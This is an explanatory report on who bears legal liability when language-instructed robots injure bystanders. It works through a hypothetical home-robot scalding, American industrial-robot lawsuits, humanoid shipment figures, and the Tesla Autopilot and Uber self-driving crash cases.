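# Who is liable when a language-instructed robot injures a bystander

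## What happens when a robot told what to do in words hurts a bystander, and who is involved?

A language-instructed robot takes its task from spoken or written everyday language and plans its own movements. Companies now sell them for factories, shops and private homes. When one injures somebody, that person may be a bystander, meaning someone who did not buy, own, operate or instruct the robot. American and European liability rules determine whether the bystander gets compensation, and from whom. Courts and legislators developed these rules mostly for ordinary products, factory machines and cars.

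This report uses one imagined accident as its test case throughout. An owner has a neighbour over for dinner. A pot of water has just boiled, and the owner tells the home robot, "take that pot to the table, quickly". The robot lifts the pot and takes the shortest path, which runs close behind the neighbour's chair. Water slops over the rim and scalds her. Her treatment, lost earnings and pain come to 300,000 dollars or euros, depending on whose law applies. Nobody meant any harm or told the robot to go past the chair.

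### From a sentence to a burn

Microphones pick up the owner's words, and speech-recognition software turns them into text. The software may also have to judge whether anyone is talking to the robot. *1X NEO Home Robot Order Today* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) announced a home humanoid called NEO with an audio feature that makes it respond only when someone addresses it. This is useful when people nearby are talking to each other. But if the owner gives an order and a second later calls out to the neighbour that the robot is coming past her, the software could ignore the warning as conversation between people, and the robot would keep its course.

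Next, a language model breaks the instruction into steps: walk to the stove, grip the handles, walk to the table, set the pot down. The plan can include every step needed to move the pot and still omit precautions most adults would take, such as putting the lid on and going the long way round the guest. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the risks of AI in physical machines, gives a similar example of a humanoid that does not work out that a full glass of milk is unsafe on a tilted table. The word "quickly" makes the problem worse because its plainest reading is to take the shortest path.

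A vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements, then carries out the plan. Perlo and colleagues explain that these models predict the next fragment of movement using the same technique chatbots use to predict the next fragment of text. *Introducing Helix 02*, from the Californian robot maker Figure, describes a system in which a slow model interprets the scene and the words, a faster one sets targets for every joint 200 times a second, and a third keeps the robot balanced and commands the motors 1,000 times a second. Figure trained the third model entirely in simulation. Simulations never match the world exactly, and if the training didn't include water sloshing in a wide pot, the arms may correct too late.

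The safety layer is there for errors like these. It consists of separate controls, such as speed and force limits or an emergency stop, meant to work whatever the AI model decides. (Figure credits its balancing model with keeping motion safe, but that model is itself a trained network, which replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code, so it is not a safety layer in this sense.) Designers tend to build such limits around collisions. The safety figures in 1X's *NEO Home Robot*, the product page for NEO, cover a soft body, joints that cannot pinch, and a low score on a crash-test measure of head injury, but not hot liquid. In the test case the robot never touches the neighbour, so it can stay within every speed and force limit and she can still be burned. A protective stop might even cause the spill. Agility's new warehouse humanoid, the subject of Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid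 That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), stops or sits down when it might hit someone. That works with a plastic bin, but when a robot carrying an open pot stops suddenly half a metre from a chair, the water keeps moving and can spill.

A person sometimes steers the robot. Owners can book a 1X employee to guide NEO remotely through a chore it does not know, or pilot it themselves with a phone app and a virtual-reality headset. Ian Stewart, a product liability lawyer writing for CLM, an American association for insurance-claims professionals, estimates that NEO is roughly 60–70% autonomous, with a remote operator supplying the rest. Because a remote operator sees the room through the robot's cameras, over a connection with a slight delay, they can turn the robot too late to avoid a bystander.

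All of these accidents look the same to the neighbour. To tell them apart, as Stewart points out, she would need the robot's decision logs, its sensor data and the exact version of the AI model that was running, but she has none of these.

### Why a programmed machine is different

A conventional factory arm moves through positions that an engineer entered in advance. After an accident, investigators can compare the arm's movements with its program to see whether the arm departed from the program or the program itself was bad.

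No such script exists for the pot. The robot's maker never specified the task and does not know the pot exists. The owner's sentence fixes the object, the destination and the pace, and leaves open the path, the grip, the lid, the distance from the chair, and what to do if the neighbour leans back. Some arithmetic gives an idea of how much that is. At NEO's listed walking speed of 1.4 metres a second, a three-metre trip takes a little over two seconds. A controller running at Figure's rate would issue more than 400 sets of joint targets in that time, all from seven words. (The two figures belong to different robots, so this is only an illustration.)

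The same seven words can produce a different movement the next day. The model computes the robot's movements from what the cameras show, and the chair may have moved or the light may have changed. Many of these models also generate their output partly at random. The maker may also have updated the software overnight; 1X advertises that NEO gains abilities with every update. A re-enactment may therefore fail to reproduce the accident, and a maker's tests can cover only a sample of what the robot might do.

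Figure could not rely on its robots to do what people asked in unfamiliar homes. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports Figure's finding that its robots completed 56% of trials in 30 homes new to them, compared with 9% for a model trained without the company's data on human behaviour. The tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and only fully finished tasks counted as completed. These percentages are not accident rates, because a robot can fail to finish a task without hurting anyone.

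Stewart goes further and describes the robot's neural network as rewriting itself through contact with its surroundings, so that a court would struggle to identify the "design" it was judging. That seems overstated for the robots now on sale. 1X says NEO learns with use, but it ties new abilities to software updates, which a company tests and decides to release. If the change came from an update, the neighbour can identify the version and the people who released it.

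### Whom the neighbour could sue

Stewart's list of candidates runs from the hardware manufacturer and the developer of the AI model to the firm that put the parts together and the owner who gave an ambiguous command. Nisevic and Ge (2026), in *When a Robot Kicks a Child*, writing after a humanoid kicked a child at a public show that June, name the operator, the manufacturer and the software developers. They add that a failure in one component can spread through components that other companies built. For the scalded neighbour, the possible defendants are these:

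| Possible defendant | What they controlled |
|---|---|
| The person who gave the instruction (here the owner) | The words, the timing, and whether to use a robot for boiling water with a guest in the room |
| The operator: the person or business that puts the robot to use and controls when and where it runs | Supervision, and the rooms and hours in which the robot works. At home this is usually the owner again; in a shop or care home it is a business |
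| The remote operator's employer | The movements during a remote session, the operator's training, the quality of the video link |
| The robot maker: the company that sells the finished robot under its name | The hardware, the choice of AI model, the safety layer, the tasks the robot will accept, the warnings, the updates |
| The model developer: the company that trained the AI model, where it is not the robot maker | The training data, the testing, and what it told the robot maker about the model's limits |
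| Suppliers of parts | The sensor, motor or chip that each one made |
| The importer or shop | The decision to sell this robot in this country, and passing on the warnings |

One company can have several of these roles. 1X makes the robot, develops its AI model and employs the remote operators, so the neighbour would not have to argue about which firm's component failed. The roles are split when a robot maker builds on a model that someone else has published for anyone to download, and the model's developer may never learn which robots run it.

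The robot is not in the table because nobody can sue it under current law. A defendant must be a legal person, meaning a human being or an organisation, such as a company, that can own property and owe debts. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the EU consider some form of "electronic personality" for the most autonomous robots, but the EU never enacted it. The neighbour would also collect nothing from a judgment against the robot, since it owns nothing.

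### The legal terms

The neighbour has no contract with any of these companies, so her main claim would be in tort. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a broken contract, for which a court can order compensation. Continental European lawyers more often use the term "non-contractual liability" for much the same thing.

The most common tort is negligence, liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. In American law a claimant has to prove a duty, a breach, causation and damage. The owner, as host, owes guests a duty of care, and the burn is plainly damage, so the dispute would be about breach and causation. The owner breached the duty if they acted less carefully than a reasonable person would have, and saying "quickly" to a machine sold for fetching and carrying is not obviously careless. The breach caused the burn only if the burn would not have happened without it. If the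 robot would have taken the same path at the same speed without the word "quickly", then saying it did not cause the burn, even if it was careless.

Strict liability is liability for harm without proof that anyone was careless. Courts have long applied it to people who keep wild animals or blast rock. A claimant still has to show that the animal or the explosion caused the injury, but the defendant is liable even after taking every precaution.

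Product liability is the liability of makers and sellers for harm caused by a defective product. Lawyers often call it strict because the neighbour doesn't have to show that anyone at the company was careless. She does have to show that the product was defective, meaning that it was less safe than the law requires. The United States and Europe test for this differently, but in both, an injury alone doesn't prove a defect. A kitchen knife, for example, is not defective just because it cuts someone.

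When the evidence is inconclusive, the party with the burden of proof loses. That is normally the claimant, who in an American civil court must show that her account is more likely true than not. If the neighbour cannot show whether the planning model, the safety layer or a remote operator failed, she may lose against every defendant, even though something clearly went wrong. Legislators can ease the burden with a rebuttable presumption, a fact the court takes as proved unless the defendant disproves it.

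### How many of these robots are in use

Humanoids are the best-counted kind of general-purpose robot, though even their counts disagree. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, put worldwide shipments in the first half of 2026 at more than 22,000, almost four times as many as in the same period a year earlier. The firm then counted over 16,000 in the third quarter, bringing the nine-month total to more than 38,000, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). The third-quarter figure is about the same as the total for all of 2025 in Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*.

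ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) collected other first-half counts, which range from 19,100 worldwide to over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. The higher count comes from a Chinese industry alliance that has an interest in reporting a large number. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) reports that the research firm IDC credited China with more than 19,000, or 77.9% of the world total, which implies roughly 24,500 worldwide. A worldwide total between 19,000 and 25,000 seems the safest estimate.

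Two Chinese companies, AGIBOT and Unitree, shipped about three-quarters of Counterpoint's first-half total. Their American rivals Figure and Tesla each shipped a few hundred robots or fewer in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). If a robot injures an American or European, its maker may well be on another continent, which makes the importer a more important defendant than its place near the bottom of the table suggests.

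Few of these robots work in kitchens. According to Counterpoint Research, over 60% of first-half shipments went to entertainment, research and producing training data, about 19% to service and guidance, 13% to manufacturing, and 5% to warehouses and logistics. That leaves at most 3%, or about 660 robots, for all other uses, including private homes. The totals also don't separate robots that take verbal instructions from those that run rehearsed routines.

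The home robot NEO takes spoken commands. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month, and its maker, 1X, promised the first American deliveries for 2026. In July, Mielnik still expected them at the end of the year, with human operators steering the robots at first (*Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, 2026). Figure's third-generation robot also follows everyday language, and Stewart dates its first test placements in homes to late 2025. Unitree sells a small humanoid, the R1, for $4,900. Tesla has begun making production-quality units of its Optimus humanoid, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of robotics news, and a New York start-up is taking deposits on a $20,000 home robot that it does not expect to deliver before 2028.

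For now, bystanders are more likely to meet a humanoid outside the home. DIGITIMES attributes most of the recent growth in shipments to shops, theme parks and other public places, where almost everyone near the robot is a bystander.

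## What have courts decided about workers hurt by industrial robots?

Factory workers and their families have brought most of the American lawsuits over robots that hit people. The robots in those cases repeated programmed movements, usually behind fences, and most of the injured workers had gone inside the fences. A home robot carrying a pot has little in common with these machines, but the neighbour would also have to show that something was wrong with the machine whose movement hurt her, and judges in these cases decided how much proof that takes.

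### How often industrial robots kill or injure workers

In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023), a researcher at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal agency that researches workplace safety, counted 41 deaths, or about 1.6 a year. Layne searched the written accident summaries in the government's census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read each match to confirm that a robot had played a part. Of the 41 robots, 34 were fixed in place. In 32 cases, the robot hit the worker while moving under its own power. In 24 cases, someone was doing maintenance on the robot, often to clear a jam or trace a fault.

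The total depends heavily on what counts as a robot. NIOSH researchers earlier reported 61 deaths for the shorter period from 1992 to 2015, according to Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways*. *Liability in robotics* (Mitchell, 2018) cites a count of only 30 in 30 years from the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), against roughly 5,000 workplace deaths of all kinds every year. Layne's figure has the best-documented method, and NIOSH still cited it on *Robotics in the Workplace* (2024), a web page the agency last updated in October 2026. The census covers only deaths at work, so Layne's figure would not include a dinner guest's death.

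Injuries are more common, and the data on them are newer. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Sener and Chen, 2024) found 77 robot accidents with 93 injuries in the severe-injury reports employers sent to OSHA between 2015 and 2022. Fixed robots caused 54 of the accidents, and mobile robots caused the other 23. In South Korea, *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counted 369 accidents that injured robot operators between 2009 and 2019, all but 14 of them in manufacturing.

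The largest set of injury claims comes from Ohio. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,076 confirmed cases, after three reviewers read 2,399 possible ones. About 85% involved only medical care or a week or less off work. A fifth were strains and similar injuries, such as those from lifting parts into a machine. Three-quarters involved robot arms that shared a workspace with people, so contact without a fence is already common in factories and usually does minor harm. However, the workers were trained adults, and the robots mostly did one known job.

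Ohio claims fell by 51% over the two decades. The deaths Layne counted stayed roughly level while yearly robot installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. Industrial robots have probably become safer per machine, although worldwide installations are a poor match for American deaths.

### Why injured workers sue robot makers

Workers' compensation largely explains who the defendants are in these lawsuits. Under this system, an employer's insurer or a state fund pays an injured employee's medical bills and part of the lost wages, and the employee does not have to prove that anyone was at fault. In exchange, the employee usually cannot sue the employer, even if the employer was careless. Lawyers call this the exclusive remedy rule.

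The payments are modest. Suresh and colleagues put the total cost of the Ohio claims at just over $8.3 million, or about $7,700 each. The 159 claims in which someone missed eight or more days of work averaged about $48,000. The totals include money set aside for future payments and are not adjusted for inflation. Workers' compensation also generally pays nothing for pain, which the neighbour's 300,000 includes.

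The rule protects the employer but not other companies, so a worker who wants more than the insurer pays sues the robot maker or the integrator, the firm that designs and installs a production line using other companies' robots. The worker has to prove a case against a company that was often not present at the accident, even though the employer ran the robot and trained the staff.

### The verdict for Robert Williams

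On 25 January 1979 a one-ton robot killed Robert Williams, aged 25, at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. The robot fetched parts from storage and had begun to run slowly. According to Guinness World Records' *First human killed by a robot*, Williams climbed into the storage rack to get parts by hand. The robot's arm struck his head. Layne writes that the robot kept working and that nobody found him for another 30 minutes.

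His family sued the manufacturer, Unit Handling Systems, a division of Litton Industries. They argued that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a noise to warn workers that it was close. The jury found for the family after two and a half hours and ordered the company to pay $10 million, as the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* recounts. Juries do not give reasons and their verdicts do not bind other courts, but the award shows that ordinary people could hold a robot maker responsible for leaving out safeguards even though the worker had climbed into the robot's path.

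Kenji Urada died in a similar way in 1981 at a Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant in Akashi, Japan. He was a maintenance worker who went inside the fence to check a robot without shutting it down completely, and its arm pushed him into another machine. His death became a standard example in writing about robot safety, but it led to no well-known ruling on who had to pay.

### Two claims that never reached a jury

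Later claimants had less success than the Williams family. Michael Payne operated a robot that handled aluminium wheels at a Superior Industries factory in Fayetteville, Arkansas. One evening in September 1994, he sent his co-workers on a break and stayed in the robot's cell, the enclosed area around it. One of them returned and found him pinned between the gripper arm and a wheel inside a drilling machine. He died two days later, and nobody had seen what happened.

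Superior and ABB, the robot's manufacturer, investigated together. They concluded that Payne had entered the cell without locking out the robot, which means cutting its power and securing the switch so that nobody can restart it. They also found that he had run the robot at 100% test speed when Superior's rules allowed 25%, and they named his inattention as the main cause, a finding in which ABB had an obvious interest. OSHA cited Superior for removing safety devices from the cell, then dropped the citation once Superior agreed to correct the violations.

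Payne's estate sued ABB for negligence and strict liability, claiming the robot's design was defective. Its lawyers offered no expert or witness testimony, only five facts ABB had admitted, including that a programming error can make a robot move unexpectedly and that this robot had no sensor to detect a person entering its area. In *Payne v. ABB Flexible Automation, Inc* (1997), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit upheld summary judgment for ABB, a ruling that ends a case without trial because the evidence could not support a verdict for the other side.

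The judges accepted that a programming error could have caused an unexpected movement, but they found no evidence that one had. They also accepted that the missing sensor might have prevented the accident, but hindsight alone did not make the robot defective. An expert's opinion or evidence that other manufacturers commonly fitted such sensors might have helped the estate. The estate also had to rule out the other causes that the evidence supported, including Payne's own conduct, and it had not tried to.

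Thomas Jones also lost, although he had an expert. He worked as a tool setter at General Motors' plant in Tonawanda, New York, where an overhead robotic loading system ran inside a fence. The German company W+M built the system to GM's specifications and sold it in 1986. The gates had interlocks, switches that stop a machine when somebody opens the gate, but GM later installed a sliding gate without one. In 1995 Jones went inside the fence, presumably through that gate, and the gripper arms hit his head and pinned him against a pedestal. OSHA fined GM for the missing interlock and for letting employees work inside the fence while the system was running.

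Jones sued W+M, its American sales office, the companies that had since bought part of the business, and the firms that had supplied the wiring and programming, including Siemens. His claims included negligence, strict product liability and failure to warn. The New York Appellate Division rejected all of them in *Jones v. W + M Automation, Inc* (2006). The defendants' experts had shown that nobody could enter the fenced area while the original system was running, so the system was safe until GM changed it. Jones's expert relied on an industry standard that did not apply to this system and that, according to the court, the design met anyway. Siemens and one of the wiring firms had made only components, and those components were sound (the section on sharing the bill covers how far that protects a supplier). Nobody had a duty to warn Jones about a danger as obvious as a moving machine. He was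 also refused a further appeal, according to a later New York State court decision.

OSHA considered GM at fault, but GM was Jones's employer and not a defendant. The court found that the companies he could sue had done nothing wrong. That left him with workers' compensation, although a clear safety violation had contributed to his serious head injury.

### Wanda Holbrook and the control program

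Wanda Holbrook was a maintenance technician at the Ventra Ionia car-parts plant in Michigan. The federal trial court's opinion in *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (2021) describes an assembly line of six enclosed zones separated by retractable walls. To enter a zone, a worker had to press a button at its door and wait for a green light. The button stopped the robots in that zone and raised the walls to keep robots in neighbouring zones from reaching in, while the rest of the line kept running.

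On 7 July 2015 the robot in zone 150 reached over a lowered wall for a trailer hitch in zone 140, failed to pick it up, and stopped with its arm across the wall. Holbrook shut down zone 150 and went in. She then had to enter zone 140 to free the arm, and she climbed over the lowered wall instead of walking round to that zone's door, so zone 140 still had power and the wall on its far side stayed down. After she moved the arm, sensors apparently registered a fixture as empty when it still held a hitch. A shift of four millimetres in the part was enough to cause this error. A robot from zone 130 swung in with the next hitch and crushed her head. Within hours, programmers changed the line so that opening any door stopped all of it.

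Safety regulators fined her employer $7,000, according to Food Manufacturing's *Widower Sues Equipment Manufacturers*. Her husband William sued five companies, among them FANUC, which made robots on the line, the integrator Prodomax, and Flex-N-Gate, an affiliate of her employer that had ordered the line. The defendants left one at a time:

- One robot maker sent an engineer to inspect the site, and he swore that none of its robots were near the accident. Butler Snow's *It Wasn't Me* (2019) describes how the company used his statement to win early.
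- FANUC left in June 2021 by agreement between the parties. The court's opinion does not mention any payment.
- Flex-N-Gate first argued that Michigan's workers' compensation statute protected it as well as the employer. In an earlier *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* opinion (2020) Judge Hala Jarbou refused to dismiss the case on that ground. She dismissed the company a year later, after both sides agreed that it had neither made nor sold the line.

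That left Prodomax, which William Holbrook said was negligent because it programmed the line to stop one zone at a time. He argued that the line should have shut down completely from the start. The companies wanted the court to treat the control program as a product because Michigan caps damages in product liability cases. Holbrook opposed this because an ordinary negligence claim would have escaped the cap. Jarbou agreed with the companies, finding that the program was a component of the line and also part of its design, because it controlled when each robot moved. The negligence claim failed, and the cap applied unless a jury found gross negligence.

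The law firm Faegre Drinker warned in *Software Liability* (2022) that the decision might be an outlier, since courts had largely found that software is not a product. Jarbou's second ground is safer for a bystander to rely on. If software that moves a machine is part of the machine's design, a fault in the software can make the machine defective, even if a court would not treat software sold alone as a product.

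Prodomax also argued that Holbrook had misused the line. Under Michigan law, a manufacturer is not liable for misuse unless the misuse was reasonably foreseeable. Jarbou found that Prodomax had actually foreseen it. The company's engineering manager had testified that the walls, even when lowered, were there to stop people crossing between zones, and the one Holbrook climbed stood only 37 inches above a platform. Prodomax said that no design could prevent every determined attempt to get round a safeguard. Jarbou replied that this might be true, and that the line might have been as safe as anyone could reasonably expect, but that this was a different defence from the one Prodomax had raised.

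Her ruling allowed the product liability claims against Prodomax to proceed. There appears to be no published verdict on them, and the parties may have settled.

### The robot arm at Tesla's Fremont factory

Peter Hinterdobler, a robotics technician, is suing Tesla and FANUC for $51 million. Manufacturing Dive reports that on 22 July 2023 he was helping a Tesla engineer take apart a FANUC robot at the Fremont factory in California. The engineer was removing a motor at the base when the arm suddenly released. According to the complaint, it struck Hinterdobler with the force of a roughly 8,000-pound counterbalance weight, threw him to the floor and knocked him out. He says his medical expenses so far are about $1 million. Plant Services' *Tesla targeted by $51 million lawsuit* (2025) says the claim is for negligent design and deployment.

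Hinterdobler filed in a state court in July 2025, and the case moved to a federal court that September. Tesla then asked to be dismissed from the case under the exclusive remedy rule. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public ruling on that request. If the court grants it, FANUC will be the only defendant left and will probably blame Tesla. The complaint offers some support for that argument, since Hinterdobler alleges that someone had moved the robot to a part of the factory not designated for such equipment. He also believes that Tesla has video of the accident and says it has ignored his repeated requests to see it.

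These cases probably make robot makers look harder to sue than they are. Judges write opinions when they rule on disputed motions, and a company with a weak defence has good reason to settle before a ruling. Still, the opinions show which arguments worked, and each can be tested against the facts of the scalded neighbour's case.

### The same arguments without a fence

Much of the defence in these cases rested on where the worker had gone. Williams was in the storage rack, Payne was in the cell, Jones was inside the fence, and Holbrook had climbed a wall. The neighbour was at a table where her host had seated her. She had no training to ignore and no gate to bypass, so a court could hardly call her conduct misuse. A pot of boiling water is also not an obvious danger to someone with her back to it. As the court in Jones's case stated it, the New York rule on obvious dangers concerns what a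 product's user knows or should notice, and the neighbour was not using the robot.

Fences also helped claimants, because they made a missing safeguard easy to see. An inspector could look at GM's new gate and say that it needed an interlock. A dining room has no equivalent, so the neighbour would have to say what the safety layer should have done, such as refusing to carry an open pot of boiling water within a metre of a seated person, and then show that this would have prevented the burn.

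The manufacturer in Jones's case won by arguing that the customer had altered a safe machine. The maker of a home robot could sometimes argue the same, for example if the owner had switched off a speed limit or installed someone else's software. But the owner in the test case only gave the robot an instruction, which is how it is meant to be used. If an overnight software update changed how the robot carries things, the maker normally made that change itself.

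Payne's case should worry the neighbour most. His estate failed because it could name possible causes but not the actual one, and she starts in the same position. An expert hired by the estate could have read the robot's program. The neighbour's expert would have no such program to read, and a defendant would hold the logs of the robot that injured her, as happened with the video in Hinterdobler's case.

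Holbrook's case suggests a way round this. Her husband, William, could challenge a design decision that anyone could understand, to stop one zone instead of the whole line, and point to an alternative that took a few hours to put in place. He did not need to explain why the sensors misread the fixture. The neighbour could likewise challenge the robot maker's decision to let the robot carry open pots of boiling water past people at full speed, without explaining how the model works. She would still have to convince a court that this decision made the robot defective, which William Holbrook had not yet done by the last published ruling.

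The bystander has one clear advantage over these workers. She is not the owner's employee, so the exclusive remedy rule does not stop her from suing the owner, and she avoids the problem Jones faced. But she has no guaranteed payment from a compensation insurer to cover her treatment and wages while she looks for proof.

An injured bystander's options depend on whether they were at work and who employs them. If a shop's humanoid robot knocks over one of its cashiers, the cashier gets workers' compensation and can usually sue only the robot maker and other outside companies. A delivery driver from another firm, hit by the same robot, can normally claim workers' compensation through that firm and also sue the shop. A customer can sue the shop, the robot maker and the other companies, but can't claim workers' compensation.

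## What do accidents in public places show about bystanders?

Injured bystanders have sued mainly over accidents on public roads involving partly or fully self-driving cars. The most fully documented case is *Benavides v. Tesla*, in which a federal jury in Miami held Tesla partly responsible for a crash that the driver admitted he could have prevented.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

George McGee bought a Tesla Model S in early 2019 with Autopilot, which steers within a lane and controls speed while the driver supervises. On 25 April he was driving in the dark on Card Sound Road, a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot would have held the car to 45 mph there, but he pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it.

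According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but sounded no alarm and did not brake. Autopilot switched off about 1.65 seconds before the impact, with only a visual alert. The Tesla hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

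McGee told the emergency operator that he had been looking down. He later accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, that the car was not self-driving, and that stopping at signs was his job. In the three months he had owned the car, he had received 23 "strikeouts" from Autopilot for inattention. He often restored the system by pulling over and shifting into Park, then back into Drive. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his access to Autopilot.

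### Why the claims against Tesla reached a jury

Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo settled separately with McGee and went to trial against Tesla alone. They claimed that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn drivers properly.

In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) lists three alleged design defects: Autopilot could be used on roads it was not meant for, it checked the driver's attention through the steering wheel instead of a camera, and the emergency braking responded only to objects in the car's lane. Tesla replied that no car in the world had all the missing features in 2019. Under Florida law, juries are to judge a design by the state of the art when the product was made. The features also had drawbacks, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's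 appeal. A car that brakes for hazards outside its lane will sometimes brake when there is no danger, and the car behind may hit it.

Judge Beth Bloom let both claims go to trial. Under Florida law a defect only has to be a substantial cause of the injury, so McGee's carelessness did not rule out a second cause. The claimants' experts said that Autopilot had made drivers complacent, and that Tesla let them use it on roads its own manual warned against. But the same experts conceded that other drivers run that stop sign without Autopilot, and that McGee might have reached for his phone without it too. Bloom ruled that the claimants did not have to exclude that possibility with certainty to get a trial.

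That approach is more generous than the one Michael Payne's estate faced after he died in the robot cell, but these claimants also brought much more evidence. Their experts named specific missing features, and they had a detailed record of what the car had detected.

On the warnings, Tesla argued that every driver knows the danger of not watching the road. Bloom thought the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and she was not convinced that danger was obvious. Tesla had stated in a commercial that the person in the driver's seat was there only "for legal reasons", and had found in its own surveys that many consumers thought Autopilot meant the car could drive itself.

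Bloom dismissed a separate claim for negligent misrepresentation. WSHB, a law firm writing from the defence side, explains that Tesla owed the victims no direct duty that could support a claim of reliance on its statements. So a bystander may be unable to sue over advertising, but she can use it as evidence of what users were likely to believe. If a robot maker's videos show its robot carrying hot dishes among dinner guests, the scalded neighbour could use them to answer the argument that the owner should have known this was unsafe.

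### How the jury divided the blame

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Hanson Bridgett (2025), a law firm, reports that it valued the losses of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million, and Tesla's motion gives $70 million for Angulo. The split then works out as follows:

| | Full compensation | Tesla's 33% | McGee's 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's parents | $59.0 million | $19.5 million | $39.5 million |
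| Angulo | $70.0 million | $23.1 million | $46.9 million |
| Total | $129.0 million | $42.6 million | $86.4 million |

Tesla's column matches the figures in Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). McGee will not pay the sum in his column because he was not a defendant, according to Reuters' *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025). The claimants can't collect that sum from Tesla either, because Florida generally makes each wrongdoer pay only its own share. The section on sharing the bill covers places with other rules.

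The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a claimant. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points to earlier Autopilot crashes, Tesla's habit of overstating what the system could do, and suggestions at trial that the company had deleted crash data.

According to the same post, it mattered that the victims were bystanders because the law bars or reduces a claim based on the claimant's own fault. Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and in most states a driver who was 67% to blame would collect nothing. Benavides Leon and Angulo had done nothing wrong, so McGee's carelessness reduced Tesla's share of the compensation but did not defeat their claims.

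The neighbour would be in the same position. Suppose a Florida jury put 67% of the blame on the owner for saying "quickly" with a guest in the room. The robot maker would owe the neighbour $99,000 of her $300,000, and she would have to recover the other $201,000 from the owner or the owner's insurer. An owner who only asked a robot to carry a pot would probably get a much smaller share of the blame than a driver who sped through a stop sign without looking.

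### Where the case stands

Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Electrek (2026), a news site that covers electric cars. After the trial, it asked Bloom to set the verdict aside. She refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The court had apparently not ruled by early December 2026.

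Tesla's supporters filed briefs on 9 July. The Chamber of Commerce and other business groups argue that the verdict punishes Tesla for offering one safety feature without adding several more, and that manufacturers will respond by offering fewer. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for limits on punitive damages, challenges only the $200 million in punitive damages. The claimants tried the case purely on strict liability, which requires no fault, but Florida allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. In *Tesla, Inc. v. Banner* (2025), a Florida state appeals court rejected punitive damages against Tesla in another Autopilot case.

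According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the whole judgment or, failing that, to cap the punitive damages at three times Tesla's $42.6 million share of the compensation. That cap would bring Tesla's total to about $170 million. Tesla has argued that the Constitution limits punitive damages to the amount of its share, which would make the total about $85 million. The two sides signed an agreement before the trial that limits punitive damages to a multiple of the compensation, but Michigan Public (2025) reports that they disagree about whether it refers to Tesla's share or to the full $129 million.

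The punitive award looks more vulnerable on appeal than the finding that Tesla was partly responsible. Appeals judges decide for themselves whether punitive damages are excessive, but they rarely replace a jury's view of the facts with their own. Since jury verdicts do not bind other courts, Bloom's reasons for allowing the trial may influence later cases more than the jury's finding.

The dispute over the crash data is directly relevant to robots because the neighbour would also depend on a defendant's logs. In its August 2025 motion, Tesla called the subject a sideshow and pointed out that Bloom had found no bad faith. That October, according to Electrek, Bloom sanctioned the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, after an independent researcher recovered data that Tesla had told the claimants did not exist. The neighbour might not be able to pay for a researcher to check what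 the defendant told her.

### Uber and Cruise

An Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. Uber employed a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to watch the road and take over if necessary, but she was looking down.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each change disrupted its prediction of her path. Uber had not designed the software to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking, but Uber had disabled that part of the safety layer when the computer was driving and relied on Vasquez instead.

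Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the next year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber could still have been liable in a civil suit, where the standard of proof is much lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a criminal conviction requires. An employer is normally liable for what its employees do carelessly at work, so Uber would have found it hard to avoid liability by blaming Vasquez. No civil court decided how much responsibility the company bore, because Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter for an undisclosed sum within two weeks of her death.

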